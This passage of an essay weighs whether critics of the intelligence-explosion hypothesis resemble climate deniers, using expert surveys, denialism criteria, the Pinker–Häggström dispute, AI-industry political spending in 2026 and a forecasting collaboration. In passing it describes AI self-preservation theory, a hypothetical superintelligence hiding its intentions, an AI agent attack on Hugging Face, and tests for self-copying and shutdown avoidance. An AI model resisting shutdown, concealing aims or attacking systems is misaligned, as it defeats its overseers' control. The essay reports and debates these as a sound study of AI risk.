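Such figures are easy to misread, as another of the institute's questions shows. The institute described three speeds of AI progress and asked the experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled each one. The average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after a critic objected. An expert who was certain that progress would be slow could still have answered 23% if she expected 23% of the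 panel to call it rapid.

### Opinions about danger

AI researchers come closest to agreement on whether the danger deserves attention. AI Impacts showed some of them Russell's argument that a highly capable machine will tend to preserve itself and acquire resources to do its task, which could be disastrous if its goals differed even slightly from ours. In 2016, 70% thought the argument identified a problem of at least moderate importance, and in 2023, 86% did. Support for giving safety research more priority rose from 47% to 70% over the same period, and Portfolio gives 72% for the latest survey.

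They agree much less about how likely a catastrophe is. In the latest survey, the median respondent put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was higher, at about 18%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents a different view of the field, based on another survey in which only 3% of researchers named this kind of risk as their greatest worry. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think there is some chance of a catastrophe and still worry more about something else.

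A person can also expect a catastrophe without expecting superintelligence. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. The study counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, so these experts were warning about something much broader than a singularity. A large cyberattack using existing AI could cause losses of that size.

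Critics who call the danger negligible therefore disagree with most of the researchers surveyed. This is closer to what Yampolskiy meant by denial than anything critics say about an intelligence explosion, but it is still far from climate change denial. The researchers were estimating a risk nobody has observed, and about half of them put it below 10%.

The field also has a rough counterpart to the IPCC, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It expects AI to improve in many specialised fields by 2028 to 2030, but says experts disagree about how much and when, and about whether sudden jumps in ability are predictable. Its account of these forecasts contains no claim as firm as the IPCC's "unequivocal".

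### Who counts as an expert

An advocate can object that AI Impacts asked the wrong people. Yampolskiy argues this way when he claims a consensus among AI safety researchers and excludes most other AI researchers as "wrong experts". He has a point about their expertise. A third of the respondents in 2016 had thought only a little or very little about when machines would surpass people. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), AI researchers rated themselves as only moderately familiar with safety research. Grace and colleagues, reporting on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

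Climate scientists also give more weight to specialists. Krista Myers and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus revisited*, surveyed 2,780 Earth scientists, many of whom did not study the climate. About 91% attributed the warming mostly to human activity. The share was 98.7% among 153 confirmed climate experts and 100% among the most published of them.

The 91% figure is important because it shows that a large majority already agrees on climate change before the count is narrowed to specialists, among whom the consensus is stronger. In AI, the supposed consensus appears only after Yampolskiy has excluded most of the field.

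He also excludes people in a way that favours his conclusion, since many researchers went into AI safety because they already thought advanced AI was dangerous. Philosophy has a similar problem. In a survey of philosophers by David Bourget and Chalmers, about 15% accepted or leaned toward belief in God, but among specialists in the philosophy of religion it was over 70%. The specialists may know the best arguments, but people who believe in God are also more likely to specialise in the subject, and the survey doesn't show how much of the difference comes from each.

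The open letters that Yampolskiy cites show how many people signed them but not how many read them and refused. At least one was about autonomous weapons, which a person can oppose without having any view about superintelligence.

Safety researchers may not be the right experts on an intelligence explosion either. They study how to make AI systems behave as intended. Whether AI research would accelerate depends on how quickly good ideas run out and whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, which economists and hardware engineers know more about. The standard that excludes most AI researchers would also exclude many safety researchers.

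Employees of leading AI companies can see the internal figures on which the answer depends, and they may know better than anyone how much AI speeds up their work. They also own shares in companies whose value depends on the answer. According to Portfolio, the latest AI Impacts survey probably includes too few of these employees, because their companies now publish less at the conferences where it found its respondents.

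Experience affects Earth scientists' answers about climate change, but it made little difference to the answers AI researchers gave in surveys by AI Impacts. In 2016, neither seniority nor citation count predicted when respondents expected machines to surpass people, though the continent where they had been undergraduates did. In 2023, 58% of all participants gave at least a 5% chance that such machines would have an extremely bad effect on humanity, as did 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations. This suggests that the best-known researchers have no body of evidence that the others lack.

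Yampolskiy's remark that scientists do not vote on facts also applies to climate change, since the planet would be warming whatever they thought. Their agreement matters to people who cannot check the measurements themselves, because thousands of researchers who have checked them are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. Nobody has yet been able to check in this way whether an intelligence explosion will happen. The views of the 47% who consider the argument unlikely to be right and the 29% who consider it likely are therefore weak evidence about whether it is right, but their disagreement is good evidence that the question is open.

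Two critics of the singularity hypothesis, the computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi and the computational linguist Shalom Lappin, argued in *AI Dangers* (2017) that the probability of a singularity is "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future", and that most researchers at the forefront of AI agree. Yampolskiy quoted the passage and replied that it misrepresents what researchers think.

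The 2016 survey is the closest in time. Only 26% of its respondents put the explosion argument in the lowest category, a chance of 20% or less, and for many of them even that is far above "exceedingly small". But the argument starts from the assumption that AI does nearly all research, and Dubhashi and Lappin were also asking whether this will happen soon, so a fairer test has to combine the two questions. Grace and colleagues found that respondents as a group gave machines a 10% chance of surpassing people at every task within nine years, and a 50% chance within 45. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people within two years after that. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 1% for the nine-year period and 5% for the 45-year period, though the calculation is crude because the figures come from different questions.

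Müller and Bostrom's most-cited researchers, who better fit the phrase "at the forefront", gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2050 and a 5% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years. Together, these estimates imply a 2.5% chance of both, though they come from only 29 people. Dubhashi and Lappin were therefore roughly right if "foreseeable" meant about a decade from 2016. But over the lifetime of a child born that year, the same estimates imply a chance of a singularity that few parents would accept if it were the chance of a serious accident.

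## Whether critics argue, and are funded, as climate deniers were

Critics of the singularity hypothesis could still argue as climate deniers do, even though they do not contradict a consensus of experts. In *Denialism*, the public health researchers Pascal Diethelm and Martin McKee (2009) described five marks by which scientists can recognise denialists. Many of their examples come from the tobacco industry's long campaign against research on smoking.

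1. Conspiracy claims. Denialists explain agreement among scientists as a secret plot. A Philip Morris report from 1983 described research on the harms of smoking as the work of an "oligopolistic cartel".
2. False experts. Companies promote people whose views contradict established knowledge and attack the researchers who know the subject. In the 1980s Philip Morris set out to recruit sympathetic scientists, whom it called "Whitecoats", to dispute the dangers of second-hand smoke.
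3. Selective evidence. Denialists cite an isolated paper that supports them, or use the weakest papers in a field to discredit the rest. Campaigners against vaccination relied on a study of 12 children that suggested a link with autism, even after 10 of its 13 authors had withdrawn the suggestion.
4. Impossible demands. Some climate deniers object that nobody has accurate temperature records from before the invention of the thermometer.
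5. Faulty logic. This includes false analogies and straw men, which are distorted versions of an opponent's argument. Pro-smoking groups have called their opponents Nazis because Hitler supported some anti-smoking campaigns.

Under Diethelm and McKee's definition, a denialist must also reject an overwhelming scientific consensus. A critic who showed all five marks while attacking an unsettled hypothesis would be arguing badly, but would not be a denialist by that definition.

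The list is also loose, because a denialist need only show "some or all" of the marks. Andy West (2016), in a guest post on the climatologist Judith Curry's blog, called this way of framing denialism "inadequately testable". He has a point, since almost anyone in a long dispute will eventually question an opponent's motives or pick a convenient example. The marks are more useful for comparing the two sides than for showing that one of them is denialist.

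### How both sides argue

Advocates have compared one prominent critic, the psychologist Steven Pinker, to climate deniers. In October 2017 Pinker spoke at the European Parliament about whether people should fear AI, and the statistician Olle Häggström was on the panel. Häggström (2017) wrote in *The AI meeting in Brussels last week* that several of Pinker's points seemed "more or less copy-and-pasted from the standard climate denialism discourse". He credited the comparison to his friend Björn Bengtsson. In *Pinker is dangerous*, Bengtsson (2017) had called Pinker's arguments "exactly isomorphous" to those of climate deniers, meaning they had the same structure.

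Pinker did speculate about motives. Part of his talk was headed "Why do intellectuals and journalists deny progress?", so he too was accusing his opponents of denial. According to Bengtsson, Pinker's explanations included a bias toward bad news, a wish to seem serious, and competition for status and grants. But Pinker was describing a mistake that many people make independently, not a conspiracy.

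Yampolskiy explains his opponents' views in much the same way. He compares AI researchers with a financial interest in the technology to tobacco representatives who told the public that cigarettes were safe, and he warns of "motivated misinformation" from governments and activists. Thorstad's five reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion do not depend on anyone's motives.

President Trump came much closer to a conspiracy claim when he dismissed calls for an AI slowdown as a "hoax". *Public Debate, Scientific Skepticism, and Science Denial* treats a US senator's use of the same word about climate change as a sign of denial rather than scepticism. But Trump was attacking warnings about AI, and holding academic critics responsible for his language would be unfair.

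The charge of false expertise also fits Pinker only partly. The historian Naomi Oreskes, co-author with Erik Conway of *Merchants of Doubt*, said in the podcast episode *Weaponizing Uncertainty* that the original merchants of doubt were four physicists. They had made their names in Cold War weapons and rocketry programmes, and they attacked research on both smoking and the climate. Pinker is not an AI researcher, but he has spent his career studying the mind, and some of his objections concern what intelligence is. Thorstad is a philosopher, but if that disqualifies him, it also disqualifies Chalmers and Bostrom, the two philosophers who did most to develop the case for an intelligence explosion.

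Pinker's use of evidence is more open to criticism. He wrote in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that events had repeatedly refuted dark predictions about technology, and that the numbers 1984 and 2001 were "good reminders" of this. In Brussels he also cited the Millennium bug. A list of false alarms cannot show how often alarms are false, because it leaves out the warnings that came true. Émile Torres, who had not yet turned against longtermism, complained more broadly that Pinker's account of human progress ignored or misinterpreted the trends that make the present dangerous. This was in a detailed critique of one section of Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now*.

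Thorstad also chose examples that suit his argument, since drugs, crops and chips are all fields where progress has become more expensive. But an advocate can use his chip figures to calculate a returns parameter of about 5, which favors an intelligence explosion. A writer trying to hide inconvenient evidence would have left those figures out. Kurzweil built his case on a chart of calculating machines, while a chart of new drugs per billion dollars would have shown the opposite trend.

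Thorstad and Marcus both make demands that evidence could meet. Thorstad asks for a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. Marcus offered a bet that evidence could make him lose, which a denialist would avoid. In 2022 he proposed to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that human-level AI would not exist by 2029, and he named five tasks by which to judge it, including understanding a film and working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

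Some advocates' claims are harder to test. Häggström drew on an essay by Yudkowsky about the reasons AI researchers give for thinking human-level AI is decades away. The researchers say that they don't know how to build it, that their present work is very difficult, and that their systems still make stupid mistakes. Yudkowsky pointed out that all of this could still be true shortly before a breakthrough. He was right that such reasons are weak evidence of a long wait. But an advocate who relied on his argument alone could keep the same forecast through fifty years of AI failures.

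Häggström raised an even more extreme possibility, which he credited to the philosopher John Danaher. A superintelligence might already exist and be hiding until it is ready to act. No observation could refute this, since the theory predicts that we would see no sign of the machine. Häggström did not claim that it was true, and he had earlier written about the "disturbing parallel" with religion.

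Pinker's reasoning is weakest where he describes the view he is attacking. He wrote that people who worry about general AI imagine a machine with "God-like omniscience and omnipotence", but Chalmers's argument requires only a machine as far above people in intelligence as people are above mice. Pinker also called disaster scenarios "self-refuting" because they assume that humans are clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. OpenAI's agents have since attacked Hugging Face, which shows that brilliant engineers can misjudge what their systems will do, even while testing them.

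Häggström's most serious complaint was that Pinker ignored an answer he had just heard. Häggström had explained a theory, developed by Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, that a machine with almost any goal will tend to preserve itself, because it cannot achieve the goal once someone switches it off. About 20 minutes later, Pinker asked why anyone would be stupid enough to program a machine to preserve itself at all costs. Häggström (2019) recalled being shocked and complained that Pinker had been repeating the same misunderstandings since 2014. If Pinker rejected the theory, he should have given a reason. This is Häggström's account, but anyone can check it against the video.

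Other parts of Pinker's case are much better. He distinguished intelligence from motivation, arguing that a system can be good at achieving goals without wanting to dominate anyone. He also argued that a mind has to learn about the world one subject at a time, at the speed of real events, so "understanding does not obey Moore's Law". Reed made a similar argument about automated AI research in 2026. This is a real objection to a rapid intelligence explosion, and nothing about it resembles climate denial.

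Advocates reason badly too. Yampolskiy answers the objection that AI will improve slowly by calling a fast takeoff "likely", then writes in the next sentence that nobody knows how fast the takeoff will be. Bengtsson's comparison is a false analogy, which is one of the faults on Diethelm and McKee's list. Someone who says that astrologers exaggerate to get customers is making an argument with the same structure as a climate denier's claim that scientists exaggerate to get grants, but that does not make the person wrong about astrology.

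Häggström avoided this mistake. He granted that the case for climate risk was "considerably more solid" and accused Pinker of ignorance for not bothering to learn what research on AI risk had found. Pinker accepts climate science. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), he listed climate change first among the threats that worry him and dismissed the idea of AI "turning us into paper clips".

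### What people said when they were wrong

Failed predictions are a harder test than a list of faults because they show whether someone will admit a mistake. AI has since passed several limits that critics set, including the one the Bringsjords chose, the conversation of a sharp toddler.

In *Tech Prophecy* (2019), Pinker wrote that AI could solve only problems for which "no stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning is necessary", and that no program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". He was describing the AI of the time rather than making predictions, but he used these descriptions as a reason to doubt a sudden takeover. That reason is now much weaker. Models now solve abstract puzzles that their developers did not train them on and do days of research engineering without help. The attack on Hugging Face, though not a takeover of the lab, was closer to one than anything Pinker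 could have cited in 2019.

In a later interview, Air Mail's *Last Enlightenment Man*, Pinker said that he did not use AI much because of its "tendency to hallucinate", which he considered "built into the architecture" of language models. Hallucination is a real fault, and a critic may raise a new objection. But the new objection does not show whether the old one still holds, because a system that sometimes invents facts can still reason in steps.

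Pinker's opponents have not always judged him carefully. *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI (Feb 2023)*, a discussion on a forum for people interested in AI risk, began with ChatGPT's summary of an interview with him. According to the summary, Pinker considered general AI an incoherent idea. One reader found that so unreasonable that he stopped reading, although he suspected the interviewer might have misreported Pinker's view. Others objected that AI could already do things Pinker had dismissed for years, and one described switching between Indonesian and Spanish in a conversation with a chatbot. Their criticism was better because it concerned what the systems could do.

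Bratton accused Marcus of changing his objections whenever AI overcame one, but offered no dated examples. Marcus's bet makes the accusation easier to check. If AI could do the five tasks in it in 2029 and Marcus then said they had never mattered, Bratton would have been right about him.

The Forecasting Research Institute has concluded from recent test results that the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating AI progress. This counts against confident claims that human-level AI is far away. It is weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because extra spending also speeds up progress.

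Advocates have also gotten dates wrong. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to be built in the twentieth century. Yudkowsky withdrew his 1996 estimate, as a person open to evidence should.

Kurzweil's record is mixed. Fluent chatbots arrived years before his date for computers that could pass for human in conversation. But nobody has built human-level software the way he expected, by scanning the brain and copying how it works.

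In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 of his predictions about 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct and another 12 "essentially correct", for a claimed success rate of 86%. A forecaster who grades his own work can decide how late a prediction can come true and still count, which is the same freedom Bratton accused Marcus of taking.

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. In November 2025 Kokotajlo acknowledged that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave a date of around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. He added that the group's forecasts had already been later than 2027 when they published. Their title made that easy to miss, but acknowledging a delay within months is very different from denialism.

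Advocates risk moving the date again and again without ever doubting the theory. A forecast of 2027 can become 2030 and then 2035, and each change will look like a reasonable response to the evidence. To avoid this, they would have to state in advance what result would count against an intelligence explosion.

### The tobacco strategy

According to Diethelm and McKee, some denialists want money from the oil and tobacco industries, some are defending an ideology or a faith, and some enjoy being mavericks. When an industry is involved, the purpose is usually to prevent regulation.

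Cigarette companies developed the method in the 1950s, after researchers had linked smoking to cancer. They could make regulation seem premature without proving that cigarettes were safe, by persuading officials and the public that scientists had not settled the question. In 1974 an executive at the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds devised a system for scoring scientists by how far they supported the industry's position. Companies later paid for research through front organisations that hid the source of the money, and in Germany they delayed tobacco control for many years.

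Oil companies copied the method. In 1998 the American Petroleum Institute planned to recruit scientists to help convince the public that global warming was "too uncertain to justify controls on greenhouse gases". ExxonMobil's scientists had confirmed that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, while the company expressed doubt about it in its publicity. The company also successfully opposed the reappointment of the IPCC's chair.

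Political ideology, as well as money, drove climate denial. According to NYU's review of *Merchants of Doubt*, Oreskes and Conway thought ideology was the main motive of the scientists who attacked research on smoking, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. These scientists opposed regulation on principle, so they wanted the same result as the companies.

The strategy works by exaggerating what scientists do not know. Shermer, in *What Can Be Done about Pseudoskepticism?*, quotes Oreskes's reply: "Just because we don't know everything, that doesn't mean we know nothing." This is a good reply to climate deniers because scientists know a great deal about the climate. They know much less about whether AI can cause an intelligence explosion, so a company that wanted people to doubt that it can would not have to invent the uncertainty.

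### Baum's warning

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum asked whether companies might one day cast doubt on the risks of superintelligence as the tobacco industry had on the link between smoking and cancer. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand a subject better, from politicised scepticism, which people express in public to achieve something else, though he acknowledged that one statement can have both motives. He took no side on whether the sceptics were right, and he allowed that politicised doubt might do some good if it prevented harmful regulation.

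Baum found little politicised scepticism in 2018. Sceptics were not paying for advertising campaigns, most of them did not seem to have ties to the industry, and much of the debate took place in academic journals in a constructive tone. He gave one exception: the AI researcher Oren Etzioni had published a quotation comparing Bostrom to Donald Trump. Etzioni later apologised and wrote that "we should refrain from ad hominem attacks". Baum observed that people who politicise doubt do not usually apologise.

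Baum did see hints of political motives in three groups, one of which was AI researchers protecting their field. Early researchers had promised too much, and the British government's science funders cut their support after a critical report in 1973. Researchers who remember such episodes may dismiss superintelligence because they fear that more hype will lead to more cuts. Baum quoted the computer scientist Peter Bentley, who told readers not to fear AI but to "marvel at the persistence and skill" of the specialists creating it. According to Häggström, Bentley had also claimed on the panel in Brussels that people could be sure superintelligence would not happen.

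Baum noted that observers had likened Pinker to politicised climate sceptics. He saw a resemblance himself, because Pinker was a senior scholar using his fame to spread doubts about a subject outside his field. Baum suspected that Pinker had started from his belief in human progress and fitted his view of superintelligence to it, but said that nobody had documented Pinker's motives. Without such evidence, readers can judge Pinker's arguments poor but can't conclude that they are political.

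The third group was company leaders, including Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Alphabet, Google's parent company. One observer had suggested that Zuckerberg dismissed superintelligence because the idea of dangerous software would be bad for his business. Baum called this suggestion conjecture, but noted that Facebook was then under pressure over fake news and had a reason to play down the risks of computers.

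People can also use belief in superintelligence politically. Baum cited a writer named Cass who had given the prospect of superintelligence as a reason not to worry about climate change. Baum replied that reducing one danger is worthwhile even if another is larger.

He expected politicised scepticism to become more likely as AI became more profitable, and gave four reasons why it could work even better than it had for tobacco:

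- The people who understand AI best also build it. Baum compared this to leaving research on smoking and cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco.
- Many AI researchers already had sincere doubts, which companies could quote without paying anyone.
- Nobody can test a superintelligence before it exists, so the uncertainty could last. Climate forecasts rest on fairly simple physics, but forecasts about AI rest on the much less simple idea of intelligence.
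- Some AI companies also run search engines and social networks, which could give them more influence over public opinion than oil companies ever had.

Baum's second and third reasons also favor the critics. If doubt about superintelligence is common among researchers and hard to resolve, much of it is probably honest.

Baum also considered the opposite strategy, in which companies talk about the danger to look responsible and so avoid regulation. He compared it to "greenwashing", in which companies advertise concern for the environment. In a survey he cited, only two of 45 projects to build general AI dismissed concerns about its risks.

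### What AI money paid for in 2026

Eight years later, the industry was spending heavily on politics but was divided, with two networks of political committees opposing each other in the 2026 US midterm elections. Leading the Future began in August 2025 and had raised more than $125 million by the end of that year. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by the opposing network, Public First Action. The figures for spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

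| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Winners among the candidates it backed for Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, lost his primary in June. The success rates are a poor guide to each network's influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Both networks also spent most of their money early. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't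 stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both largely stopped supporting candidates directly after the primaries.

Leading the Future publicly aims to prevent regulation that the industry dislikes. It can do this without anyone doubting superintelligence, because a politician can oppose state AI laws while expecting superintelligence next year. Its strategist Zac Moffatt said that it supports candidates who want "a national regulatory framework on AI", according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* explains that such committees disagree mainly about whether one federal system should override state laws.

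One critic of the network, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, said that it wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI safety and technology regulation altogether, as Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports. If she is right, the network shares the tobacco industry's goal of avoiding regulation but uses a different method. Tobacco companies had to cast doubt on research because it was the main argument for regulating them, whereas an AI company can threaten to fund a lawmaker's opponent without mentioning research.

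Doubt about superintelligence would also be awkward for some of the donors. Brockman helps to run OpenAI, which needs investors to believe in powerful AI, so it has more reason to deny that AI is dangerous than to deny that it could be powerful. Baum expected that if companies politicised the subject, they would mainly deny the danger.

Public First's money comes largely from people who believe in very powerful AI, but the candidates it backed mostly promised more ordinary policies. Representative Valerie Foushee wants to regulate chatbots and require transparency, and Representative Celeste Maloy has proposed evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. Neither policy depends on an intelligence explosion. A sceptic can still suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that would burden its rivals more than itself, or of the kind of greenwashing that Baum described. Even so, the comparison with climate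 change fails here, because the equivalent would be one oil company paying for a campaign to limit oil drilling that outspent the rest of the industry's.

Baum had wondered whether employees of AI companies would resist their employers' politics. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after many OpenAI employees objected to its part in Bores's defeat. Another donor, the investor Ron Conway, said he would not give again.

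The network's spending also failed to win over some of the politicians it helped. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulation. The industry did not persuade the public that AI is safe, either. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. But Leading the Future may not need public support to prevent a federal law. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate, so a minority can block it.

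Build American AI, a nonprofit, is the part of the network that most resembles the tobacco industry's front organisations. HR NEWS reports that the nonprofit can run advertisements about political issues without disclosing its donors, and that the campaign for stricter rules also has a transparency problem. Hidden donations would make it hard for outsiders to detect payments for false doubts about superintelligence, but they are not evidence that anyone is making such payments.

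## What calling critics deniers does to the debate

Calling people deniers, even inaccurately, could do some good if it made companies more careful or persuaded governments to act sooner, and some advocates might accept the unfairness for that reason. Whether it would have these effects depends on how people react, and researchers have little evidence about that in the case of AI. Baum wrote in the *October Newsletter* of his institute, GCRI, that talented researchers had studied debates about global warming in great detail but had barely studied debates about AI.

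### What users of the label hope to gain

Yampolskiy wants people to call out AI risk denialism, as they do with denialism in history and medicine, because he thinks misplaced doubt keeps money and effort away from AI safety. A harsh word like "denier" may draw attention to a neglected danger. It may also make a famous person hesitate before dismissing the subject in a sentence, which could lead to safeguards sooner.

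Some evidence suggests that threats to reputation deter false statements. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum, 2018) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to a randomly chosen group of US state legislators, warning them of the damage to their reputations and election prospects if fact-checkers caught them saying something false. Legislators who got the letters were significantly less likely to make false statements. But this depends on fact-checkers being able to check the claim, and they could not check whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

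Baum suggested spreading the message "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI". Pinker had written that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build artificial general intelligence, when dozens existed. People could correct this clear mistake without calling him a denier. Baum also warned that public criticism can make AI developers less willing to listen, give the critic a reputation for negativity, and help professional contrarians who enjoy the fight.

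Talk of AI catastrophe might also distract people from more immediate harms. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) responds to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this worry in three experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. People were much more concerned about the immediate risks than the catastrophic ones, and the catastrophic headlines did not reduce that concern. However, none of the headlines accused anyone of denial, so the experiments did not test whether calling critics deniers distracts people.

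### Remedies that need a consensus

Baum preferred the word "misinformation", which he defined broadly enough to include claims later found to be false. He acknowledged that people who predict superintelligence and people who predict that nobody will ever build it can't both be right, but that nobody yet knows who is wrong. By his definition, advocates could be spreading misinformation without knowing it. He therefore asked for extra caution in applying the word to any claim about superintelligence.

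He and Yampolskiy proposed many remedies, and only some of them require experts to agree:

| Remedy | Proposed by | Does it need a consensus? |
|---|---|---|
| Call out denialism | Yampolskiy | Yes, because he defines denial as contradicting one |
| Educate AI researchers and prominent commentators | Both | Yes, if the aim is to teach them that one side is right |
| Damage the reputations of people who spread falsehoods | Baum | No, if anyone can check the claim |
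| Warn people about a false claim before they hear it | Baum | No, if anyone can check the claim |
| Build a consensus, then publicise it | Baum | Only for the publicity |
| Steer journalists toward questions that are really open | Baum | Yes, about which questions are closed |
| Acknowledge people's motives before contradicting them | Baum | No |
| Let scientists from other fields judge the evidence | Yampolskiy | No |
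| Make developers show that their systems are safe | Yampolskiy | No |

Newspapers misled their readers when they gave equal space to both sides of the "debate" over whether people are warming the planet. Baum suggested that journalists cover the real disagreements instead, such as those over nuclear power and carbon taxes. For superintelligence, he proposed debates about government regulation and about what values the machines should have. Those debates are worthwhile, but journalists who covered only them would be treating superintelligence as a settled prospect.

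People tend to reject information that threatens their self-worth, so Baum recommended telling AI researchers that their work is impressive before explaining why superintelligence might be possible. Calling the same researchers deniers conflicts with this advice and seems likely to make them less receptive. Baum would take the same care with advocates, some of whom have built their lives around the prospect of superintelligence and may find it just as hard to hear that it isn't coming.

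Yampolskiy himself cites research that recommends a gentler approach. It advises speakers introducing general audiences to AI risk to let people think through the effects of human-level AI for themselves, to mention credible people who are worried, and to avoid overly vivid disaster scenarios.

### Evidence from the climate debate

Baum recommended publicising a consensus because studies of climate communication had found that telling people who reject climate science that scientists agree makes them more likely to accept it, whatever their politics. These people tend to believe that scientists disagree.

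The effects on belief are small, though. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Bojana Većkalov and colleagues ran an experiment with 10,527 people. A message about the consensus substantially reduced their misperceptions of how far scientists agree, by about half a standard deviation. It changed their beliefs about climate change itself by a tenth of a standard deviation or less and did not directly increase their support for public action.

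An honest message of this kind about an intelligence explosion would have to say that AI researchers are divided, and that more of them doubt the argument for it than accept it. If the message had any effect, it would probably make the public more sceptical. Advocates could do better with a message about the danger, which most of the researchers surveyed agree deserves attention.

Research on the word "denier" is weaker. In *Climate denier, skeptic, or contrarian?* (2010), Saffron O'Neill and Maxwell Boykoff objected that such labels lump together people with very different views, and that talk of denialism gives the debate a moralistic tone. In *Labeling opinions in the climate debate* (2015), Candice Howarth and Amelia Sharman reviewed the labels both sides use, including "alarmist", and argued that these labels contribute to polarisation. The first is a short letter and the second a literature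 review, so neither measured how much harm the word does.

The objection that "denier" lumps different people together applies more strongly to AI than to climate change. Climate deniers reject much the same findings, whereas the supposed AI deniers doubt very different claims from one another. Bender's complaint that people use the word to dismiss opponents without answering them is also harder to reject for AI, where scientists have no settled answer.

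### When the two sides worked together

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried the opposite of name-calling. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical of the risk, and paired them off to work out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published the results in 2024. (This is Josh Rosenberg, not the Louis Rosenberg who wrote about AI denialism.)

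The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views, and moderators stepped in when a discussion became combative. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

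| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
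| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small change in forecasts on the main question had little to do with the discussions. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public responded to AI that spring, after the release of GPT-4. About as many sceptics lowered their forecasts as raised them.

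The participants disagreed because they started from different assumptions, not because they misunderstood each other. Both sides could summarise the opposing arguments well. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried participants started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones.

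They and the researchers also came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly events before 2030 that might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would alarm the sceptics, and its absence would reassure the others. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. AI's near-term economic effects and its progress in many abilities were even weaker cruxes, so the test results that advocates and critics quote at each other may change few minds.

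The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it cannot show how most people would respond. It did not ask directly about an intelligence explosion. It also had no comparison group of sceptics whom the other side called deniers, so it doesn't prove that politeness persuades people better. Scholars who work with their opponents on ordinary research questions report more changes of belief. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), about 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. But those scholars could often test their theories against each other in a joint study, which nobody can yet do with superintelligence.

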